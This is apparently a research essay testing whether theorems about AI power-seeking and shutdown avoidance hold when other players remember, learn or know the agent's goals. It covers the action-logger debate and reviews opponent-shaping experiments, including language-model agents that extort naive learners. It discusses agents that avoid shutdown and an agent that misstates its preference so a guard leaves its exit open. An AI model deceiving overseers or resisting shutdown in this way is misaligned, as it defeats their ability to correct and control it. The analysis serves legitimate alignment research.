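If the agent can't observe what the others remember, the augmented process is only partially observable. Suppose the guard in the fork stands aside when he is calm and jails the agent when he is angry. If the agent can see his mood, it faces a deterministic MDP either way. If it can't, and he is angry with probability $q$, it faces the same odds at the hub as with a guard who jails at random with probability $q$, because it passes the hub only once and has no chance to learn his mood first. The process then lacks the copy that the power-seeking theorems need, as it does with the randomising guard.

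An agent that meets the guard repeatedly could work out his mood from what he does. It would then act on its *belief*, the probability it gives to each memory he might have. A partially observable process becomes an MDP if beliefs are the states, but the agent may pass through infinitely many beliefs, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues require finitely many states.

Hidden memory also makes best responses much harder to find. An algorithm can solve an ordinary finite MDP in time polynomial in its size. According to Garrido-Merchán's survey, the partially observable version is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited, and PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be far harder. With no limit, some versions are undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

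Zhu and Lin show where in this range an opponent falls if he draws a policy before play begins and then keeps to it, like the caretaker with his single coin toss. The hidden part of the state never changes, but finding a best response is still as hard as solving any MDP in which an unseen setting, fixed at the start, determines the kernel and the rewards. The exact difficulty of those MDPs is an open question, though Zhu and Lin report a common conjecture that such MDPs aren't much easier than partially observable problems in general.

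If an agent has to discover the other player's rule by playing, that player's memory can also make learning computationally hard. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, study an opponent whose policy is fixed but unknown. If the policy depends only on the current state and the step number, learning a best response is as easy as learning to act in an MDP. If it can depend on the whole history, the problem is as hard as *learning parity with noise*, even in a deterministic game with two states and two actions per player. In that problem, a learner has to find certain secret positions in a string of bits. It sees random strings and is told whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no polynomial-time method can solve this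 problem.

With a clock, an opponent of this kind needs only one bit of memory, to track whether the running total is odd or even. An agent that could see that bit would notice which of its moves flip it, and would soon have a small MDP to solve. The problem is hard because the agent can't see the bit and doesn't know the rule.

The power-seeking theorems apply to optimal policies, no matter how the agent found them. When the other players have hidden memories or unknown rules, a real system may fall well short of optimal play, so the version of the argument for retargetable decision-makers is more relevant.

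### What the extra states do to the count

If the agent can see what the other players remember, the augmented process is an MDP and the theorems can apply. The theorems concern reward functions on states, which now include the other players' memories. In grim trigger, for example, suppose we replace the game's payoffs with independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, for the states "still trusts the agent" and "holds a grudge". While the other player trusts it, the agent can keep that trust or destroy it, so it can get the better of the two rewards and its POWER is 2/3. Once the other player holds a grudge, the agent can't change that, just as it couldn't leave a jail, and its POWER is 1/2.

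With tit-for-tat, the POWER is 2/3 in both states, because the agent can always move from either to the other. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of the rewards.

Memory can also reverse the tendency in the fork. Suppose the guard stands aside, and a clerk in room A asks the agent a question when it arrives and never forgets the answer. If there are $k$ possible answers, this divides room A into $k$ final states, just as $k$ alcoves would. For an agent that maximises average reward, with independent rewards on states, going left is optimal with probability $k/(k+2)$, which is 1/3 for $k=1$, 1/2 for $k=2$ and 5/6 for $k=10$. If the rewards don't depend on the clerk's memory, room A counts as one final state and the probability is 1/3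 for every $k$.

If room A stands for shutdown, the clerk could be an engineer who records the system's last message before switching it off. A choice of three messages is enough to make shutdown optimal more often than not, provided the system's rewards differ as much between messages as between being on and being off.

The effect reverses if the listener is in room B. Going right then leads to $k+1$ final states and going left leads to one, so going right is optimal with probability $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Other players' memories can weaken or strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown, depending on where the agent has to be to influence them.

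### The action logger

Before Turner and colleagues published the final version of their theorems, a commenter using the name Ofer put a related objection to Turner. Ofer considered adding a device to any environment, however complex, where the device records every action the agent takes and affects nothing else. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the graph of states becomes a regular tree, in which each state has the same number of branches and no two paths meet. The tree below each state then has the same structure. With independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is equal at every state, and no action is more likely to be optimal than another.

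In the fork, this has the same effect as attaching rewards to whole sequences of button presses. If the agent presses one of two buttons at each of $T$ steps, with $T$ at least 2, there are $2^T$ possible records, each with its own final state. Half of them begin with "left", so left and right are equally likely to be optimal first presses. This would be true even if the guard always jailed the agent, because the agent could keep pressing buttons in jail.

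Ofer thought it absurd that a small, inert device could remove the tendency to seek power, and concluded that independent rewards on states were the wrong way to measure that tendency. The device may not be necessary, because in a deterministic world whose laws also determine the past from the present, the physical state already records every action the agent has taken, unless two actions have exactly the same effect.

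A player who remembers every action is a logger of this kind. Garrido-Merchán also describes the repeated game with the whole history as the state. If a grim trigger player remembers every round, the histories that follow a defection branch just as often as those that follow cooperation. The agent's POWER is then the same whether or not the other player holds a grudge. When the state recorded only the grudge, the two values were 2/3 and 1/2, even though the other player behaves identically in both models.

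Endless memory also violates the theorems' premises. It requires infinitely many states, and because the record always grows, the agent can never stay in a state or return to one it has left. The corollary about shutdown compares states in which the agent can stay, and here there are none.

### Turner's replies

Turner accepted the mathematics. He said that if every record has its own independent reward, there is no tendency to seek power, and the POWER measure correctly shows none. The dispute was over which reward functions and states are worth considering.

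He argued first that real goals have structure. People don't usually want a robot to care about its exact sequence of button presses. If one carries a distribution of rewards over the original states into the logged version, every record that ends in room A has the same reward, and Right is still optimal with probability 2/3. The tendency disappears only if one replaces this distribution with one that gives every record a separate reward.

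Ofer agreed that realistic goals are structured and wanted to give simpler reward functions more weight. This causes a problem for the counting argument, which pairs each reward function that favours left with a shuffled one that favours right, because the shuffled one may take longer to describe. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, suggested that the difference would be small enough to leave the majority roughly intact. He withdrew the claim when a commenter pointed out that describing the right shuffle might require describing the whole environment. If that adds 100 bits, the usual weighting by simplicity makes the shuffled reward function $2^{100}$ times less likely than the original. Power-seeking may still be common among simple goals, but the theorems don't prove it.

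Turner also argued that the modeller isn't free to invent states. The designers decide what information the agent receives and what actions it can take, and the world determines the rest. Pac-Man, for example, produces one "game over" screen. If a modeller counted that screen as an astronomical number of different states, most reward functions would favour dying, but the model would misdescribe the program. Another commenter replied that this only moves the choice to the designers. Turner answered that the designers' choice is a fact about the system that one can discover.

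This reply assumes that what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, so it is less helpful when other people have memories. If a guard acts on a grudge that the agent's inputs don't show, those inputs are not the states of an MDP, and the modeller has to add the missing information. In other cases the inputs already contain a log. Ofer's original example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including its own messages. Turner agreed that if the chatbot could keep writing no matter what the customer did, and its rewards depended on the text alone, optimal policies would have no particular tendency. But Ofer had in mind a chatbot whose reward depends on what the customer pays, so it might gain from manipulating the customer.

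### Actions and their effects

Turner's last objection was that the logger is supernatural, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. A destroyed robot can't change what a security camera films, so with a camera the usual reasons to avoid destruction apply. Ofer responded with the example of a robot shut in a box, where it is still observed but can't affect anything outside. If the box is a small part of the world, the robot has little more effect on the world than a destroyed one, yet it can still determine what is recorded.

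Turner develops the same distinction in an essay that compares utility functions over two kinds of history. *Observation histories* record everything the agent sees. *Action-observation histories* also record everything it does, even when its actions have no effect. In his example, an agent watches a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later moves don't change the image.

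Dying leads to a single observation history, while flipping a different pixel leaves $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$ possible ones. So for every utility function over observation histories, at least $10^{196}$ out of every $10^{196}+1$ of its shuffled versions assign survival at least as much utility as death. This tendency disappears for utility functions over action-observation histories, because a dead agent still chooses among 10,000 ineffective moves at each step, and death and survival therefore lead to equally many histories.

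Rewards on states lie between these extremes. If the image has four pixels and the agent cares only about the final image, surviving lets it reach at most 16 outcomes instead of about $10^{29}$ histories, so the guaranteed majority is far smaller.

The effect of adding other players' memories to the state depends on whether the agent can still influence those memories once it is switched off. Let room A in the fork stand for shutdown, and suppose the rewards can depend on what a witness remembers.

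| What the witness remembers | Final states on the left | Final states on the right | Chance that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Every button press, even after shutdown | $2^{T-1}$ | $2^{T-1}$ | 1/2 |
| Every button press until shutdown | 1 | $2^{T-1}$ | $2^{T-1}/(2^{T-1}+1)$ |
| One of $k$ last messages before shutdown | $k$ | 2 | $2/(k+2)$ |

With 11 button presses, the third row gives 1,024/1,025. This row is also the most realistic for a machine that is really off, since it takes no actions for people to see. The second row is closer to the case of a prisoner in a watched cell. A witness with a perfect memory can therefore either remove the tendency to avoid shutdown or make it almost certain.

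### Rewards that ignore memory

All these changes require rewards that differ between memories. If rewards depend only on physical states and nobody acts on what they remember, the theorem again holds in full. The chance of reaching each physical state is then the same whatever the record contains, so the agent gains nothing by consulting it. The agent has the same physical options as before, and the swap argument applies to the rewards of the physical states. In the fork, right is again optimal with probability 2/3 in every row of the table.

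But a system may well care about what people remember, as a sales chatbot would if its reward were a customer's rating. How much it cares makes a large difference. Suppose the reward of each physical state is uniform between 0 and 1, and what the clerk remembers adds a bonus of between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Even with unlimited possible answers, the agent can't gain more than $\varepsilon$ by choosing among them. Left is therefore optimal with probability at most

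$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \varepsilon - \tfrac{\varepsilon^3}{3}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is about 0.38, whereas $k/(k+2)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. This supports Ofer's intuition that a trivial log shouldn't matter, and Turner's view that the structure of the goals prevents it from mattering. However, the result covers only one distribution of rewards, not every orbit.

Restricting rewards to physical states isn't enough when people act on what they remember. In a modified version of the fork, an agent that goes left spends every night in a lobby and every day in room A, while an agent that goes right spends every night in the hub and each day in room B or room C. With no guard, swapping the lobby with the hub and A with B turns the left branch into an exact copy of part of the right branch, so Theorem 6.13 favours right. If a guard at the hub remembers which exit the agent used the day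 before and closes it, the agent has to alternate between B and C.

Everything here is deterministic, and the guard needs only one bit of memory. The agent's long-run distribution on the right is half in the hub, a quarter in B and a quarter in C, while on the left it is half in the lobby and half in A. No relabelling of the states turns one distribution into the other. The guard's memory has the same effect as a coin toss because it forces the agent to divide its time between B and C.

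The conclusion fails along with the copy. Take the orbit in which one of the six physical states has reward −1 and the others have 0:

| State with reward −1 | Better side without a guard | Better side with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby or A | Right | Right |
| Hub | Left | Left |
| B or C | Tie | Left |
| Start | Tie | Tie |

Without the guard, right is better in two arrangements and left in one. With the guard, left is better in three and right in two, so right is no longer optimal for "most" reward functions. Left isn't either, because if the unusual reward is +1 instead of −1, right is better in three arrangements and left in two. Under independent uniform rewards, the guard lowers the probability that right is optimal from about 0.62 to exactly 1/2.

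Adding an exit restores the copy here too. If the hub also led to a room D that the guard never closed, the agent could spend every day there. The theorem would then favour right again, because swapping A with D and the lobby with the hub gives the required copy.

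## Stationarity: when the other players learn

A guard who closes the exit the agent used the day before has a memory, but his rule stays the same. A guard who learns changes his rule, becoming stricter after some experiences and more relaxed after others, so the agent's induced kernel changes too. Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges then no longer applies. The problem for the power-seeking theorems arises earlier, because some of the quantities in them no longer have a definite value.

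### A kernel that changes

POWER averages the optimal value of a state over many reward functions. If the guard jails nobody in January and half of all visitors in June, the hub's optimal value differs between the two months. The hub therefore has no single POWER and no single set of available visit distributions.

Long-run shares of time may not exist. Suppose the fork starts afresh every day, the agent always goes right and picks room B, and the guard takes longer and longer to change his mind. He stands aside for one day, jails the agent for two, stands aside for four, jails it for eight, and so on. At the end of each relaxed period the agent has spent about 2/3 of its days so far in room B, and at the end of each strict period about 1/3. The share keeps swinging between these values, so this policy has no recurrent state distribution, which Theorem 6.13 needs for its comparison.

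In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) warn that agents learning together can adapt to one another in an endless cycle. They also describe a problem for the many learning methods that store old experience and train on it repeatedly. Experience collected before the other agents changed reflects a transition kernel that no longer applies.

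### Adding the learners to the state

We can restore stationarity by treating what the other players have learned as part of the state. Their policies have parameters $\theta$, which could be one number for the guard or millions of weights for a neural network. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every player keeps its policy fixed for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. An update rule then computes each player's new parameters from its old ones and the record of play. The next set of policies depends only on the current set and on what happened under it, so the joint policies form a Markov chain. The agent's behaviour is part of the record that the others learn from, so it influences every later policy in the chain.

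Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the players update after every step and call the result an *active Markov game*. From one agent's point of view, the state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the other players' policy parameters, and their update rule gives the probabilities for the next $\theta$. This is the same construction as for memory, with parameters in place of memories. The kernel for the pairs is constant because the update rule stays fixed while the policies change. If a learner also changes how it learns, for example by taking smaller steps as it gains experience, $\theta$ has to include the step size or a clock.

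### A guard who learns

Suppose the agent plays the fork once a day. The reward is 0.5 in room A, 1 in room B, and 0 in room C and the jail. If the agent goes right, the guard jails it with probability $q$. He raises $q$ by 0.1 after each right turn and lowers it by 0.1 after each left turn, keeping it between 0 and 1.

An agent that treats the current guard as frozen compares 0.5 on the left with $1-q$ on the right. Since today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow in its model, it maximises each day's reward separately, however patient it is. Starting from $q = 0$, it goes right five times and earns 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on average. At $q = 0.5$ it is indifferent. If it goes left when indifferent, $q$ falls to 0.4, the agent goes right for an expected 0.6, and $q$ returns to 0.5. From then on it averages $(0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55$ a day. (If it goes right when indifferent, it averages 0.5.)

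An agent that includes $q$ in the state goes right at $q = 0$, earns 1, and then goes left at $q = 0.1$ to bring $q$ back to 0. It averages 0.75 a day, and no plan does better in the long run. An agent that never undoes the increases in $q$ ends up in jail every day. To repeat a right turn at the same $q$, the agent must first undo the increase with a left turn, and the two turns together earn $1-q$ plus 0.5, which is at most 1.5 over two days.

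| Guard's $q$ | Left pays today | Right pays today | Choice with the guard frozen | Choice with $q$ in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Right | Right |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Right | Left |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 0.6 | Right | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | Left |
| Above 0.5 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Left | Left |

The first agent knows the exact value of $q$ every morning, so it isn't short of information. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for dealing with changing opponents into five groups of increasing sophistication: ignore the change, forget old data, respond to a known set of opponent types, learn a model of the opponent, and reason about the opponent's own reasoning. An agent that tracks $q$ perfectly but expects no further change does about as well as a method that forgets old data can, and it still does 0.2 a day worse than an agent that models how the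 guard learns.

For $q$ between 0.1 and 0.4, the optimal choice in the frozen model is the branch with more rooms, but in the larger process it is restraint. The agent's goal is the same in both cases. It holds back in the larger process because if it went right today, it would lose access to room B later, so restraint gets it more of what it wants.

Restraint isn't optimal for every goal, though. If the rewards of the four rooms, including the jail, are independent and uniform, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, then always going left is optimal with probability 1/4 and alternating is optimal with probability 3/8. With the remaining probability of 3/8, the jail's reward is high enough that the agent should go right every day until it is jailed for good. In the frozen model at $q = 0$, going right every day is optimal with probability 2/3 and gives the agent room B or C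 every day, which no policy can actually achieve.

Including $q$ in the state also gives POWER a definite value again. With the same rewards and equal weight on every day, the agent's POWER in the frozen model is 3/4 when the guard is at $q = 0$ and 2/3 when he is at $q = 1$. In the larger process it is 43/60 (about 0.72) whatever the guard's current setting, because the agent can always move him to any other setting. The frozen model therefore overstates the agent's POWER when the guard is relaxed ($q = 0$) and understates it when he is strict ($q = 1$).

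The theorems can apply to this process too, since it has finitely many states. If each state records the day's room and the guard's setting, the agent can stay forever in "room A, $q = 0$" by always going left, or in "jail, $q = 1$" by always going right. Because there are two such states, Corollary 6.14 implies that most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than room A. If room A stands for shutdown, the agent tends to avoid it. But the corollary applies only because the agent can stay in jail, and the agent can't stay in room B.

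### The price of the larger state

This example stays finite because the guard moves in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1. Most learners' parameters are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, a case the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) works with discretised parameters, which makes the number of states finite but very large. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that remembers one round has five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Rounding each to the nearest tenth gives 161,051 policies for one player and about 26 billion pairs of policies for two. Rounding can also erase the learning, since a player who changes a probability by 0.01 at a time would be rounded back to the same value after every step.

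Sometimes a much smaller summary of the other player is enough. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies games with hidden roles and replaces the other player's parameters with that player's beliefs about the agent's role. With two possible roles, the belief is a single probability. The paper proves that if the other player updates by Bayes' rule and its response to each role is fixed, the agent's policy affects that player's behaviour only through this belief. People whose habits of judgement are also changing would not satisfy this condition.

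The agent usually can't see the parameters either, so the larger process is only partially observable, as with hidden memories. Kim, Riemer and colleagues have their agent infer from observed actions what the others' policies are and how they change. The inferred values then replace $\theta$, and any theorem that assumes full observability holds only as far as the inference is accurate.

The third difficulty is that, while the others are still learning, the process may pass through values of $\theta$ that it never returns to. Kim, Riemer and colleagues describe the limit as a distribution over states and policies that repeats with some period $k$. If learning converges to fixed policies, $k = 1$. The alternation at $q = 0$ and $q = 0.1$ has $k = 2$. They choose average reward as the agent's objective because it depends only on this limit, and they note that it is the same for ways of learning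 that reach the same limit at different speeds.

The same property makes Theorem 6.13 less informative about what happens before the players settle down. An agent that clashes with its overseers for fifty years before settling has the same average reward as one that reaches the same arrangement in a week. The limit can also depend on where the players started. Kim, Riemer and colleagues remove this dependence by adding random noise that fades over time to every player's updates. Their method requires that the agents can always get from any physical state to any other, which a permanent jail would prevent.

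### Experiments on influencing other learners

In *opponent shaping*, an agent acts to steer what another agent learns. The usual target is a *naive learner*, which adjusts its policy as if the other agents' policies were fixed. Most experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two naive learners typically end up defecting against each other.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA. A naive learner with parameters $\theta_1$ tries to increase its value $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ against the opponent's current parameters $\theta_2$. A LOLA agent tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the opponent's next learning step, and takes into account that $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$. Two LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

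LOLA looks only one step ahead and needs to know how its opponent learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, instead treated each episode as a single move in a larger game whose state consists of both players' policies, and trained an agent, M-FOS, on that game with standard methods. Over 100 updates, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, so the naive learner would have done better by always defecting instead of learning. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting.

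Shaping can go badly wrong when both agents try it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other, and a crash has a payoff of −100. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game because each went straight in order to teach the other to swerve.

An experiment by Kim, Riemer and colleagues resembles the fork with the learning guard. Two players each choose between B and S and prefer to match, but the agent prefers matching on B, while its opponent, a simple Q-learner, starts out preferring S. In 20 runs, an agent trained on average reward consistently played B, receiving zero reward until the opponent's estimate for S fell far enough that the opponent switched to B. A comparison agent that also modelled the opponent's learning but discounted future rewards often settled for S.

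Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied the question in language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, which chose each move by producing a single token. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive copy updated its weights after each episode, while the shaping copy updated only after the trial and received a running count of past outcomes. After training, each pair played 100 games. The results below are averages over five training runs unless marked.

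| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each (ten runs) | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each (ten runs) | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, but a shaper led its opponent to the stag every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper trained the same way exploited its opponent almost completely, so whether the learner gained or lost from being shaped depended on the game's payoffs. An ordinary learner given the shaper's extra information didn't produce these effects. The experiments used one small model and no conversation, so they don't show how larger models that can bargain in words would fare.

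In these experiments the opponent learned by changing its weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed that an agent with frozen weights can be shaped too. They trained sequence models, which base each move on the whole game so far, against randomly chosen fixed policies. The models learned to identify the policy they faced and respond to it within a 100-round game. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen model still adapted during each game. Freezing a language model's weights therefore doesn't make its policy stationary unless the state includes what the model has seen.

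Two extorters trained against each other drifted towards cooperation. Agents that played half their games against other learners and half against fixed policies also learned to cooperate, in ten runs with each of two training methods. They went back to mutual defection if the researchers told them whom they were facing or removed the fixed policies from training.

The most recent result is from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, DUOS, learns a rule for updating its own policy, using only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

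Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match onwards. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. This control is useful because some fixed policies can also extort a learner. It shows that the cooperation here came from the way DUOS kept changing its policy. An induced MDP with either player frozen would leave out that effect.

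DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds, so it doesn't exploit every partner. But in the game of chicken, it mostly crashed against two other shaping methods because neither side swerved. In a larger game about collecting coins, it learned only an ordinary learning rule, probably because the form of the rule allowed little else. The clearest demonstrations of shaping are still in games with two players and two moves.

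### When a frozen model is good enough

A frozen model can still be accurate if the others learn slowly compared with how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that at each step at most a share $\delta$ of the next-state probability shifts, whatever the agent does, and let $r$ be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. After $t$ steps the frozen kernel misplaces at most $t\delta$ of the probability, and the error matters by at most $r/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible gap between the values of two states. Adding up these errors with discounting, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ to get an average per step, the frozen model misjudges any policy by at most

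$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\, t\delta\, \frac{r}{1-\gamma} = \delta r \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2.$$

This is $81\,\delta r$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $9{,}801\,\delta r$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that looks ten times as far ahead needs the other players to learn roughly 120 times as slowly for the same guarantee. In experiments, the designer can control how fast the other players learn. Kim, Liu and colleagues note that larger values of $K$ and $H$ make the policies change less often.

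The learning guard shows where the approximation breaks down. If the agent discounts by $\gamma$ per day, the frozen model's policy is exactly optimal up to $\gamma = 0.5$. Alternating at the low end becomes optimal at $\gamma = 0.8$. Between those values, the best policy goes right more often than alternating does, but still holds back sooner than the frozen model's policy would. If the guard moves by $\varepsilon$ a day instead of 0.1, the threshold for alternating at the low end becomes $\gamma = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is 0.998, so an agent has to care about the next 500 days or so before alternating is optimal.

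A slower guard does not help an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. An agent using the frozen model eventually earns $0.5 + \varepsilon/2$ a day, which is 0.5005 for the slow guard, while the planner still earns 0.75. Slow learning postpones the loss and makes it slightly larger. The shutdown results for average reward therefore can't rely on the claim that people adapt slowly.

Changes that the agent doesn't cause are easier to model, because the modeller only has to add the time to the state. Kim, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier test of this kind, in which the opponent had already trained against copies of itself and the experimenters loaded a slightly more advanced version each time, so the agent's moves never entered the opponent's training data. A large population whose members learn mostly from one another is close to this case, since one newcomer hardly affects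 what they learn.

Assuming this independence when it is false can make training counterproductive. In a small zero-sum game, Kim, Liu and colleagues trained one agent to anticipate its own learning but not its influence on the opponent, and its performance declined during training. An agent that also accounted for this influence learned to win.

Freezing the others is also reasonable once they have converged, but only for policies close to the one they converged against. Suppose the agent has gone left every day for years. The guard has settled at $q = 0$, and every record of his behaviour fits a guard who always stands aside. A frozen model built on those records predicts that going right every day will pay 1 a day. That is correct on the first day, but by the eleventh the guard jails the agent every time.

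## When others respond to the agent's goals or options

The learning guard takes ten right turns to become fully strict, because he can learn only from the agent's behaviour. A guard who already knows the agent's goal can respond on the first day and never change his rule. For any one goal, the agent then faces an ordinary MDP with a constant kernel. But agents with different goals face different MDPs, and the power-seeking theorems compare goals within a single MDP.

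### A guard who knows the goal

Suppose the guard at the hub closes whichever exit leads to the room the agent prefers. If room B has the higher reward, he closes exit B and the agent comes out in room C. If room C has the higher reward, he closes exit C. Nothing here is random. An agent that goes right always ends up in the worse of the two rooms, so if it maximises its long-run average reward, right is better only if

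$$R(A) < \min\bigl(R(B), R(C)\bigr).$$

If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the three rooms is equally likely to have the lowest reward, so right is optimal with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 when there is no guard. A guard who always closes exit B also closes one exit every time, but the probability is then 1/2, because his choice of exit doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

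The swap argument fails at its first step. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1. The guard closes exit B because the agent prefers B to C, so going right yields 1 and the agent goes left. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes them 3 and 2. The argument requires that the agent can now go right and collect 2 in room B, as it collected 2 in room A before the swap. But the agent still prefers B to C, so the guard closes exit B again. Going right still yields 1, and the agent still goes left.

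A swap argument does work in the opposite direction. If right is strictly better, room A has the lowest reward of the three. Exchanging A's reward with B's or C's makes that other room the worst, and the guard then sends the agent there, so left becomes better. Each reward function that favours right therefore produces two that favour left, and no two produce the same one. So in every orbit, at least twice as many reward functions favour left as favour right. In the earlier orbit of 30 arrangements, 16 favour left, 8 favour right and 6 are ties. Without the guard, the counts were 2, 10 and 18.

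Adding the missing information to the state worked for memory and learning, but it doesn't help here. Including the agent's goal in the state gives a single constant kernel, but agents with different goals start in separate parts of the enlarged process, can't move between them, and have different options there. The swap argument applies only if they have the same options.

The guard doesn't have to be certain of the goal. Suppose that with probability $p$ he correctly identifies the preferred exit and closes it, and that otherwise he closes the other one. With uniform rewards, right is then optimal with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{p}{3}$. This probability is 1/2 if he guesses by tossing a coin, and below 1/2 if information about the agent's goal makes his guess better than chance.

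### Knowing the goal and watching the behaviour

Turner and colleagues discuss designers who hope to deactivate an agent if it begins to misbehave. These designers respond to what the agent does, so they would respond the same way to two agents that behaved identically, even if the agents had different goals. The designers' suspicions can be included in the state like any other memory, and the kernel is then the same for every reward function.

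The difference matters because an agent can mislead people who rely on its behaviour. Suppose the agent has to tell the guard which room it prefers, and the guard closes the exit to that room. An agent that wants room B can name room C, and exit B stays open. Right is again optimal with probability 2/3. The premise fails when others learn the goal in a way the agent can't influence, for example by reading its code or training records.

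Even then, whether knowing the agent's goal affects the outcome depends on what the others want. Suppose the guard only wants to protect room B, and closes exit B only when he knows that the agent prefers B to C. An agent that prefers B ends up in C, and an agent that prefers C goes there anyway, so going right always leads to room C, as if the guard closed exit B every day. Knowing the goal lets this guard close the exit less often without changing where the agent ends up, but it can change the outcome when a guard wants to frustrate the agent.

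### Responding to what the agent could do

Other people may know what an agent can do without knowing what it wants. In a lending game, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay or steal it.

| Outcome | Borrower gets | Lender gets |
|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 0 | 0 |
| **Loan repaid** | 1 | 1 |
| **Loan stolen** | 2 | −1 |

If the borrower cannot steal, the lender lends and each gets 1. Adding the option to steal raises the borrower's value from 1 to 2 if the lender goes on lending. But a lender who re-optimises foresees a loss of 1 and refuses to lend, so the borrower's value falls from 1 to 0.

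This seems to contradict the earlier proof that an extra option never hurts an agent when the other players' policies are fixed. The borrower's best result in each case shows why it doesn't:

| | Lender lends | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrower can only repay** | 1 | 0 |
| **Borrower can repay or steal** | 2 | 0 |

Each column is an induced MDP with a fixed lender, and moving down a column never lowers the borrower's value. The loss comes from changing columns as well, going from the top left to the bottom right. The proof does not cover that comparison because the lender's policy changes.

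The borrower would be better off giving up the option to steal, provided the lender can see it do so. A deposit that the borrower forfeits if it steals has this effect. If the deposit is worth more than 1, stealing pays less than repaying, so the lender lends and the borrower gets 1.

To see how this affects tendencies across goals, suppose we draw the borrower's reward for each of the three outcomes independently from a continuous distribution. Before it meets the lender, the borrower can publicly give up the ability to steal, and it can always decline a loan.

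| Lender's policy | Chance that keeping the ability is better | Chance that giving it up is better |
|---|---|---|
| Always lends | 1/3 | 0 |
| Refuses anyone who could steal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Refuses only those who would steal | 0 | 1/6 |

The middle lender doesn't know the borrower's goal. With goals drawn this way, a borrower who takes the loan is as likely to steal as to repay, so the lender expects to break even. If a theft cost him more than 1, his best policy would be to refuse.

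His rule depends only on the borrower's abilities, which the state can record, so one kernel covers every goal and the premise of the swap argument holds. A borrower that keeps the ability can only end with no loan, while one that gives it up can choose between no loan and a repaid loan. The borrower still does best by keeping more outcomes within reach, but it has to give up an ability to do so. The third lender treats borrowers with the same abilities differently according to their goals. A borrower that would rather repay gets its loan from him without giving anything up.

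### Worst-case opponents

A cautious planner may not know how others will respond and may prepare for the worst. In a *robust* MDP, the planner knows only that the next-state probabilities lie somewhere in a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The usual maximum over actions becomes a maximum of a minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

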